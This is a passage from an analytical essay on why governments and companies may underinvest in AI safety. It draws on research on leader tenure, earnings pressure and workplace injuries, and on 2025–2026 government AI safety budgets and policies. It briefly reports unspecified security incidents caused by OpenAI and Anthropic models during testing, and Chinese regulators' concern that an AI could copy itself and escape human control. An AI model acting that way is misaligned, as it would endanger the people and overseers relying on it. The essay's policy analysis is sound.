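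The central government rotates officials so that they carry out its orders, and Eaton and Kostka accept that this helps. Frequent moves also make it harder for an official to build a local following that could threaten the ruler. Rotation may therefore help a ruler stay secure enough to plan far ahead, while discouraging his subordinates from doing the same. This matters for AI safety because a national leader does not inspect AI companies himself. Inspectors who expect to be in another city in three years have good reason to accept a report that looks fine without investigating further.

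Ward, Cao and Mukherjee (2014), in *State Capacity and the Environmental Investment Gap in Authoritarian States*, found a different problem in autocracies, where more capable states had more of all three air and water pollutants in the data. This fits their model, in which an autocrat, much like Olson's, wants as much revenue as he can get and divides his budget between infrastructure and environmental protection. When the state becomes better at collecting money and getting things done, he spends more on both, but spending on infrastructure rises faster, and the environment gets worse because infrastructure pollutes.

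In this model, the ruler's encompassing interest leads him to promote growth, as Olson predicted, but still leaves the country more polluted. An autocrat who treated AI in the same way would raise spending on both development and safety, and he could truthfully announce a record safety budget every year while the danger grew. An elected government could do the same. An outsider would therefore learn more by comparing how fast the two budgets grow than by looking only at the size of the safety budget.

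### Disasters that recur

Governments learn from earthquakes and floods because these disasters recur. About 250 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 6, and around ten a year kill people. An AI catastrophe may have no precedent, so every country may, like Spain, have little experience to learn from.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger exists and that, if it does, it strikes once every five years on average. After twenty years without a strike, the leader should lower that chance to about 2%. If the danger would instead strike with a probability of only 1% a year, the same twenty years should lower the chance only to 45%. A ruler who has been in power for twenty years has therefore probably learned a great deal about frequent dangers, but knows hardly more about rare ones than a new prime minister does.

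Smaller AI accidents could alert governments to the danger, as small earthquakes do. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, suggests that the effect would be real but might not last. The next year, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Experts had already been warning about the state's levees for some time. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the fall, but Healy and Malhotra think the concern had largely faded.

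After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a programme of better levees, due for completion in 1978. It pushed the date back to 1991 and then to 2008, and the levees were still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005. A secure ruler might have finished them, because a very long reign can cover the roughly forty years in the extended schedule. But the work could slow down even without a change of president as memories of the flood faded, which can happen under a secure ruler too.

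Safety measures can also increase the damage when they fail. *Political economy of natural disaster damage* (2014) points out that people who trust a dam build more behind it, so its collapse destroys more than a flood would have if the dam had never been built. Katrina and the Japanese earthquake of 2011 were the costliest disasters on record, and both struck places that had taken precautions. Similarly, companies and governments that trust their AI safeguards will give AI systems more to do. This is usually sensible, but it may leave those who pay for safety research more exposed to whatever the research missed.

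Japan can enforce strict building rules without giving another country a military advantage, and its earthquake risk does not depend on how carefully its neighbours build. A government that slows AI development, by contrast, may lose its lead to a rival and still suffer a catastrophe if the rival is careless. The earthquake studies therefore measure how governments behave when prevention costs them only money. A government that prepares well for earthquakes might still refuse to slow AI development.

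## Studies of earnings pressure, investment and safety in companies

Companies build the most advanced AI systems and decide how carefully to test them. The company in the earlier calculations discounted the future at its investors' rate of 10% a year. But managers set the safety budget, and they may be much less patient than shareholders. A chief executive with a time preference of 2% and a one-in-seven chance of leaving each year has an effective discount rate of about 16%. At that rate, a harm ten years away has a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.37 for shareholders. Earnings pressure can shorten managers' horizons further.

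### Stein's model of hidden cuts

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, explained how managers could neglect the future even when investors are rational and care about it. Investors in his model cannot see everything a company spends on its future, so they use this year's profit to judge how good the business is. A manager can raise that profit by cutting spending that investors cannot see, such as maintenance or training, but this reduces later profits.

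Suppose a manager can cut investment that investors cannot see by 10. This adds 10 to profit now and takes 15 off later profits, so the company loses 5 overall. Investors who expect no cuts mistake the extra 10 for a sign of a better business, and the company's market value rises by 30. If the manager gives 30% weight to current market value and 70% to the company's true value, he gains 9 from the cut (30% of 30) and loses 3.5 (70% of 5), so he makes it.

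Managers then face the same problem as politicians who secretly cut prevention before an election. Investors expect the cuts and subtract 10 from every reported profit, so cutting no longer misleads them. But if a manager stops, investors still subtract the 10, and he looks worse than he is. The company's market value falls by 30, so he loses 9 and gains only 3.5 from the healthier company. Every company therefore keeps cutting, and each is worth 5 less than it could be. With these numbers, a manager comes out ahead by stopping only if the share price makes up less than about 14% of what he cares about.

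The trap exists only for spending that outsiders cannot observe. Company accounts usually report research and development as one total, so investors cannot tell how much goes to AI safety. If a developer published an audited figure for safety spending, investors would notice a cut and would not mistake the savings for a better business. They might still welcome the cut if they thought the spending was wasteful.

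### Cuts to research and other investment

Many managers say their companies might act as Stein's model predicts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, asked about 400 financial executives what their company might do if it seemed likely to miss its profit target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance. About 55% said it might delay a new project, even if this slightly reduced the company's value. These answers are fairly credible because they are unflattering, but the survey didn't measure how much companies actually cut or whether the spending was worthwhile.

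Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared American companies listed on the stock market with similar private ones, whose managers face less pressure from outside investors. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most strongly to news about profits, as one would expect if earnings pressure caused it. However, companies choose whether to list, and those that stay private may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

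Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found that companies that just met their profit forecasts had slower growth in research spending and produced less innovation afterwards. Managers who just missed their forecasts received lower pay. Using a model of the whole economy, he estimated that short-term pressure slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which would leave incomes about 2.5% lower after fifty years.

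Shareholders in Terry's model have a reason to accept the pressure of profit targets, because the targets also discipline managers who would otherwise spend too much on projects they like. A shareholder who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated could easily see safety research as one of these projects, and would then want the pressure to continue.

### Injuries and pollution near the profit forecast

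Safety can be expensive, which makes it an obvious place to save money. One American oil drilling company estimated that over a decade it had spent the equivalent of 7% of its total income on worker safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) tested whether companies neglect safety when they are trying to reach a profit forecast. The study matched financial data with injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, had collected from individual workplaces. This produced 35,350 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 companies.

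Caskey and Ozel compared companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them by a wide margin. Companies that only just meet a forecast are more likely than others to have taken special steps to do so. Those steps can prevent a large fall in share price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, Caskey and Ozel's summary of their research, gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent.

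Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that only just met their earnings target, depending on the method, and the summary puts the difference at roughly 12%. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, used similar OSHA data and found an average of 7.75 recorded injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. A 12% increase on that average would be about one more case a year per 100 workers.

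Among companies that narrowly met their earnings forecasts, Caskey and Ozel found more injuries where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. This suggests that spending cuts and heavier workloads both contributed to injuries. Employees with heavier workloads may skip precautions to work faster or get tired from longer hours. American companies do not have to publish what they spend on safety, so the study could not show directly that these companies had cut it.

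Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that finished close to them. If a rush of orders had raised both profits and injuries, the companies with the biggest rush should have beaten their forecasts comfortably and had the most injuries. Earnings pressure is therefore the more likely explanation, although companies that finish close to their forecasts may differ from others in some other way that affects safety.

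The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions and in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more. It was also weaker among companies that did a lot of business with the government, which often restricts bids from companies with poor safety records. These conditions give even impatient managers a reason to prevent injuries, because the company soon suffers for them. Governments could apply the last condition to AI by refusing to buy from developers that neglect safety.

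Workers have some bargaining power with a company, unlike people who live next to its factory. Thomas, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Meet, Beat, and Pollute*, found that American companies released more toxic chemicals in years when they met or just beat profit forecasts. The companies report their own emissions, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be in the same position as the factory's neighbours, because they would neither work for the developer nor buy from it.

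### Companies that more analysts follow

The analysts who make these forecasts also watch how companies behave, and this seems to improve safety. Bradley and colleagues studied 31,336 yearly workplace records from between 2002 and 2011. Companies at the 75th percentile for number of analysts had 16.4% fewer injuries than companies at the 25th percentile. Companies with more analysts were also more likely to tie executives' pay to safety, and they invested more in safety.

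The 16.4% comes from a version of the test that does not adjust for lasting differences between companies or industries. The relationship held under every adjustment tried, but the weakest estimate was less than a quarter of the strongest.

To check that analysts caused the difference, the study used 16 closures and mergers of brokerage firms, which led analysts to drop companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Injury rates at the affected companies rose by 33% relative to similar workplaces elsewhere. An increase supports the study's argument, but one this large is hard to believe. A company usually loses only one analyst after a closure or merger, and that should not do twice as much damage as going from many analysts to few. The true effect is probably much smaller.

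The finding is consistent with Caskey and Ozel's. When Bradley and colleagues added a marker for companies that met their forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, those companies still had more injuries. Investor scrutiny therefore seems to make companies safer in general but more dangerous when they can only just meet a forecast. The published version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* also reports that analysts mattered more in companies with weak internal governance, where nobody else was watching managers closely.

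Private-equity buyouts offer a rough way to compare the two effects, because they remove both quarterly forecasts and analysts. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, whose 2017 study Bradley and colleagues discuss, found that injuries fell significantly after private-equity firms bought listed companies. Relief from short-term pressure apparently outweighed the loss of analysts. However, the new owners usually watch managers closely, so these companies still faced scrutiny.

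Analysts can only monitor what somebody measures. In 2017 a Morgan Stanley analyst praised the manufacturer TE Connectivity because its injury rate had fallen from 0.47 to 0.26 per 100 employees in four years. Nobody can publish a comparable figure for the chance that a company's next AI model will cause a catastrophe. Coverage by more analysts would probably pressure an AI developer to avoid embarrassing incidents, but the analysts would have little idea whether it was investing too little in protection against the worst ones.

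### Share prices and quarterly reports

Sceptics of the whole theory point out that share prices depend heavily on profits in the distant future. If a company's profits grow by 5% a year and investors discount them at 10%, about 63% of its share price comes from profits more than ten years away. Investors also pay billions for biotechnology companies that have never sold a drug. This is good evidence that investors are not simply impatient.

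Stein's model doesn't require investors to be short-sighted. Investors can reward a distant payoff if they can see the work behind it and estimate what it will earn, as they can with a drug in clinical trials. Safety research produces no such earnings. It lowers the probability of a loss, and most of that loss would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

Changes in how often companies must report provide another test of the theory. Britain required quarterly reports in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found little change in investment when the requirement began. Stout's *SEC's Semiannual Reporting Proposal* summarises a companion study by the same researchers, which found no significant rise in investment after the requirement ended.

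This counts against a large effect, but it is a weak test. British companies could meet the quarterly reporting requirement with a short description of their business instead of full accounts. After the requirement ended, roughly 91% of companies kept reporting quarterly through the end of 2015, according to the Cato Institute, so few had any relief from quarterly reporting by then. About 40% of the hundred largest had moved to half-yearly reports by 2017.

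In the United States, by contrast, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, found that investment fell substantially as companies began to report more often. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. The change in reporting was larger than Britain's because many companies had previously reported only once a year. It also happened half a century ago, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen if companies now reported less often.

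The SEC proposed on 5 May 2026 to let listed companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. President Trump had raised the idea in 2018 and pushed it again in September 2025 (Axios, *SEC proposes rule to allow public companies to report twice a year*, 2026). The SEC argued that compulsory quarterly reports lead managers to favour short-term results over capital spending and research, according to a comment letter by CCMR (2026).

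A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published on 23 November, still listed the rule as a proposal and said that final versions of some of the SEC's planned rules should arrive in early 2027. FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investment, supports the proposal as a step towards reducing short-termism. But a group of Wharton professors argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

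Even if the SEC adopts the rule, earnings pressure may hardly change, because most of it comes from earnings announcements rather than official reports. *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), written by a group of accounting researchers, makes this distinction and supports giving companies the choice. In one study it cites, about 80% of quarterly filings came after the company had announced its earnings, and share prices barely reacted to those filings.

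If quarterly reports became optional, many of the largest companies would probably still announce their profits every quarter. The Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) reports that speakers at a conference in October expected analysts to object if large companies stopped. A listed AI developer that kept announcing them would still have a forecast to meet every three months. A developer that remained private would have no quarterly reports to give up.

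### From workplace injuries to rare catastrophes

Injuries are common enough for managers to learn from them. A workplace with 145 employees, the median in Bradley and colleagues' data, records about eight cases a year. If cuts to training raise that number by 12%, the workplace will have about one more injury a year, and the company will soon start paying for it. If the same cuts raise a company's yearly risk of a catastrophic accident from 1% to 1.12%, they will cause, on average, one extra accident in more than 800 years. No manager would notice that difference, so the injury studies probably understate how tempting it is to neglect rare catastrophes.

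Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that managers do not stay long enough to care about preventing very rare accidents. He quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, on why organisations struggle to make anyone accountable for this: managers hold their posts for only a few years, and company strategy has to satisfy investors every quarter. A manager who stays three years on average has a hazard of leaving of about 33% a year. With a time preference of 2%, this manager gives a harm ten years away a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the elected leader in the earlier calculations.

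Trout relies here on sociological studies of organisations that handle dangerous technology, including nuclear weapons and oil rigs. In these studies, many managers resist safety spending when it reduces profits. The studies do not compare long-serving managers with those who soon left, so they do not show that longer tenure would solve the problem.

Airline crashes are a closer comparison for serious AI accidents, because they are rare and can kill hundreds of people. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Financial trouble can therefore affect the risk of serious accidents as well as minor injuries. But airlines have far more incidents to learn from than AI developers do, and a strict regulator investigates them.

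A workplace can also have a good injury record and still be seriously dangerous. BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people. The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work, and on the day of the explosion, managers were on board partly to congratulate the crew on that record. Preventing falls and cut hands takes different work from preventing a blowout, so a company can do the first well while neglecting the second. Similarly, a low rate of harmful chatbot answers would be poor evidence that a developer had guarded against losing control of its systems.

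Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, because premiums can turn the risk of a distant loss into a yearly expense. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that costs $10 billion, and a safety measure costing $4 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, a manager who drops the measure adds $4 million to annual profit and has a 99.5% chance of getting through five years without an accident. If an insurer charges the expected loss, dropping the measure raises the annual premium by $5 million. Profit immediately falls by $1 million a year, so even a manager who cares only about this year's profit has a reason to keep the measure.

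This depends on the insurer noticing the difference, which is hard without past accidents to base a price on. Trout thinks insurers are better than young companies at planning for rare disasters, partly because regulators make them hold enough capital to survive bad years. He also concedes that underwriters can sell too much insurance now and leave the consequences to their successors. (He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper.) Insurance also does least for the worst outcomes, because an insurer never pays more than the policy's limit and so has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster just above that limit from human extinction.

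Managers do have a reason to make that distinction, since extinction would kill them too. A manager who cuts training on a factory floor is unlikely to be injured as a result, so the injury studies may understate how careful managers at AI developers would be if they believed the danger was real.

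## What governments have spent and done on AI safety

When companies have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, a government can pay for safety work itself or force companies to do it. There is little public evidence that China and the Gulf monarchies do more of this than the United States or Britain, as we would expect them to if long tenure made rulers patient about AI. However, secure rulers' spending is much harder to see.

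The table lists each government's main AI safety body and rules. A dash means that information is missing, not that a government spends nothing or has no rules.

| Government | Main body | Money and staff | Binding rules on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions | No budget or staff of its own in October 2025 | Rules for chatbots since 2023; mandatory standard for AI agents in preparation |
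| United Arab Emirates | Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which also directs AI investment | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi Data and AI Authority, which also promotes AI | – | – |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, at a university | S$50 million in 2022 for the research centre that became the institute | Mostly voluntary guidance |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | $10 million a year | No federal law; state laws in California and New York |
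| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, before an extra £120 million | None specific to advanced models |
| European Union | European AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, not all working on safety | AI Act |

### China's policy on loss of control

In April 2025 Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012, told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger early and respond to emergencies.

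Chinese regulators had already written in their first AI safety framework, in September 2024, that nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, they added in version 2.0, a year later, that such an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. That version also made preventing loss of control a principle of AI governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle covers threats to human survival.

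In May 2026 three Chinese agencies told developers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would be the first in the world, according to Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI.

China has done less to build an institution that tests models. It launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 as its counterpart to the American and British institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. They suspect the government backs it largely to gain a place in international discussions. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025)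 reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that in October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

Several of the association's members do test models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has used software from Britain's institute to examine Chinese and foreign systems for catastrophic risks. These members pay for such work from their larger budgets, so China could be spending a fair amount on safety without outsiders being able to add it up. China's support for AI development is easier to see. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan called for stronger AI governance, but also for using AI throughout the economy.

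China has also accepted delays in deploying AI. In 2023 its companies postponed chatbot launches for months while regulators finished rules for generative AI. However, those rules were largely about political content and required chatbots to respect "core socialist values". In 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

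This fits the earlier finding that autocrats invest well in their own protection. That helps AI safety where the party's interests overlap with everyone else's, since an AI that escapes human control would threaten the party too. But a chatbot that never criticises the party could still help someone design a pathogen.

Chinese state media have rejected any general slowdown. When the heads of three American developers proposed moderating the pace of AI development in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports. China is adding safety rules while pushing development hard, much like the autocrat in the earlier pollution model.

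### Xi's age and the 2027 party congress

Xi is 73. He had the two-term limit on the presidency removed in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022 without promoting an obvious successor. The next party congress, due in 2027, could extend his rule or begin a handover.

If he has a 20% chance of losing power at the congress, and otherwise has the secure ruler's 5% effective discount rate from the earlier calculations, the weight he gives a harm ten years away falls from 0.61 to 0.49. That is still more than four times the elected leader's 0.11. This one-time risk has a limited effect because it reduces the weight of every later harm by the same fifth, whereas a yearly risk of losing power would compound. His age matters more for distant harms, since he would be 93 in 2046.

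Uncertainty about the succession may do more damage among officials below the leader. Olson argued that doubt about who will rule next shortens time horizons throughout a country, and an official who starts a ten-year safety programme now cannot know whether the next leader will want it. In the earthquake studies, the autocracies that best prevented deaths had ruling parties with strong internal rules. China's ruling party has such rules, but Xi weakened one of its more important ones when he removed the term limit.

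### The Gulf monarchies and Singapore

The Gulf monarchies come closer to Olson's secure ruler. Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince who runs Saudi Arabia's government for his elderly father, is 41 and could rule for more than forty years. In the United Arab Emirates, President Mohamed bin Zayed made his son crown prince of Abu Dhabi in 2023. A ruler with a time preference of 2% and a 1% yearly hazard of losing power would weight a harm thirty years away at 0.41, compared with 0.001 for the elected leader. The actual hazard may be higher than 1%, since Mohammed bin Salman became heir by displacing a cousin.

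Both countries invest in AI on the scale Olson would predict. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the president's brother, has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Abu Dhabi is also building a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough power for several large cities. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which manages roughly $900 billion, created an AI company called Humain in 2025.

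These rulers' spending on preventing an AI catastrophe is much less visible than their investments in AI. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 published a framework in 2025 for testing its models for dangerous abilities, which must cost money. But without safety budgets to compare with the investments, the closest existing test of Olson's argument can't show whether such rulers' patience extends to prevention.

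Both countries have reasons to spend little on AI safety. Neither develops the most advanced models, so much of the benefit of their safety research would go to foreigners. Their funds also own shares in AI developers and would lose money if development slowed. But a fund that invests billions in a developer could require more safety work as a condition of the investment, at little cost to itself. If a Gulf fund did this publicly, it would be fairly good evidence for Olson's theory.

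Singapore is a different kind of test because one party has governed it since 1959, with orderly changes of prime minister. In 2022 it gave S$50 million to a university research centre, which it designated as its AI Safety Institute in 2024. Its 2024 budget promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing power, talent and industry. The centre's grant is about 5% of that amount, although the centre also works on privacy and other matters unrelated to catastrophe.

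### Safety money in the United States and Britain

The American government's centre for testing AI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had reported in July that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The American economy is nearly eight times as large as Britain's, so on either funding figure Britain spends at least 45 times as much relative to the size of its economy. Neither figure includes work by intelligence agencies or research funders.

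In July 2026 the Trump administration pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The centre's yearly budget is 0.2% of that total, or 1% of the yearly amount if the pledge is spread over five years. Even the corrected version of Jones's rough estimate, 0.18% of American GDP, would be over $50 billion a year, though that would include private spending and growth lost to delay.

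Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year and a permanent basis in law. He thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say what the centre would need.

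In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised Britain's AI Security Institute an additional £120 million. Spread over four years, this would raise its yearly budget by about half. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the listed items in the whole package at £621 million, including £415 million for security.

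The security total includes £130 million for cyber defence and £165 million for detecting and treating disease. Both would limit the damage from misuse of AI but would do little about loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is paying for the laboratory.

The new funding followed several security incidents. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models caused them during testing, and that the incidents put pressure on governments to act.

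### What survived a change of government

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Presidents can issue executive orders, and revoke those of their predecessors, without a vote in Congress.

The American testing centre lasted longer. Congress gave it $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, so its budget stayed the same when the president changed, but its work was greatly affected. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, according to Transformer. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The next director resigned after a few months. Two former officials told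 the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House.

The budget shows none of this. The administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models and delayed an OpenAI one, but the centre had little influence on those decisions. Transformer describes the export controls as the outcome of a struggle between the president's advisers.

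The British institute fared better after a change of governing party. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, changing "Safety" in its name to "Security". Sunak's party was about 20 points behind in the polls when the institute was founded. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, a leader who is almost certain to lose has little reason to favour results that voters can see, so the model predicts investment in the future in roughly this situation. One prime minister is weak evidence for the model, though, and Sunak also seems to have taken a personal interest in AI safety.

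The institute may have survived because it was immediately useful. It regularly finds weaknesses in new models that other agencies miss, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Even a government that cared only about the next election would have had some reason to keep it.

Laws are harder to cancel than executive orders. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The duties in New York's law begin in January 2027, two months after the midterm elections. The European Union passed its AI Act shortly before the European elections of June 2024. The Act's duties for developers of the most capable models began in August 2025 and include reducing the risk of losing control of those models.

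Delaying a law's start date gives companies time to prepare. It also lets politicians take credit for the law before an election and leave the costs until after it. In this case that helps the long term, because politicians can pass laws that would have been too costly with immediate effect. The state laws are still under threat, because the Trump administration and much of the industry favour replacing them with a single federal framework (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

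### The 2026 midterm elections

In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A Gallup poll a year earlier found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Most people may have had privacy or jobs in mind rather than extinction.

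Two groups with money from the AI industry spent on opposite sides of the issue. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants lighter rules. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided when the figures came out.

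Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that it persuaded more voters. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a primary for Congress. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First had spent $15 million to support him. But Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in November. Both groups largely stayed out of the general elections, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), so the November results are a poor measure of what their money achieved.

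Voters' clearest decisions were about data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that these measures were the closest AI came to being on the ballot, and that 21 of them were in Ohio. Data centres are large, local and visible, so Healy and Malhotra's work on disaster spending suggests that voters would care much more about them than about tests for loss of control. A politician who won by opposing a data centre has no obvious reason to pay for such tests.

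During the campaign, Senator Jon Ossoff, whom Georgia re-elected by a wide margin, said that technology billionaires were warning that AI could cause extinction while building bunkers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast from 80,000 Hours, which campaigns for AI safety, Wiblin ranked AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans.

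Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need the support of four Republican senators. To override a presidential veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, might get that many votes.

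Politicians in both parties now have a reason to support AI safety that they lacked two years ago. But that reason depends on the public staying worried, and such concern can fade quickly, as it did with flood defences after Hurricane Katrina.

### Other explanations for the differences

Leaders' security in office explains little of this record. Britain and the United States both hold regular elections, but their safety budgets differ greatly. The United States and China both put development first despite their very different political systems.

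Rivalry is a good explanation for the similarity between China and the United States. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to keep the country ahead in AI, and Chinese state media treat American calls for restraint as an attempt to hold China back. Britain is not competing for first place, so it gives up little besides money when it invests in safety. Rivalry may also explain why the Gulf states invest heavily in AI, but we can't infer from it whether they neglect safety.

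Leaders' beliefs about AI risk seem to matter at least as much as their time horizons. Trump cannot seek re-election, so he should be freer than most elected leaders to pay for prevention. But he doesn't share the fear that AI could escape human control and says nobody can hold back its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). His safety policy is the voluntary White House Accord, whose oversight committee should meet by the end of January 2027.

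Chinese regulators take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but policymakers there generally see AI as a technology they can govern. Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. A leader who thinks ordinary regulation will be enough has no reason to slow development, however long he expects to rule.

Administrative capacity is a weaker explanation, because it depends partly on how much a government is willing to pay. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the American centre has trouble hiring experts who could earn far more in the private sector. This is surely true, but the British institute has the same problem and still employs more than three times as many people.

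Seven governments are too few to separate the effects of so many possible causes with much confidence. Role-play exercises can at least put similar people in charge of rival powers. Facilitators ran 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, over four years and reported that AI races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation. This is weak evidence about tenure, because no player risks losing power in a real election or coup.

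Earlier AI policy is a somewhat better test of the horizon argument than behaviour in 2026. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, patience matters little, so patient and impatient governments should now behave similarly. If the argument is right, they should have behaved differently earlier, when the danger seemed distant.

China did not act first, contrary to this prediction. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. They think this interest gained official standing partly through foreign events such as Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. Britain founded its institute that year, and China launched its association in 2025. China's leaders may have been patient enough to start a decade earlier, but there is little sign that they saw a danger to prevent at that time.

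## What AI companies have committed and who controls them

If earnings pressure makes companies neglect safety, AI developers whose leaders don't have to fear investors should spend more on safety than other developers do. This is hard to test because safety spending is mostly secret and most leading developers give outside shareholders little power. But several leading developers made costly safety decisions in 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to tell investors who controls it before it listed on the stock market that November.

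### Founder control at Meta and Alphabet

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, report results every quarter, but shareholders who dislike the results cannot replace the people in charge. Both companies' founders hold shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has long had about 60% of its votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, have together long had just over half of Alphabet's votes, although a hired chief executive runs the company.

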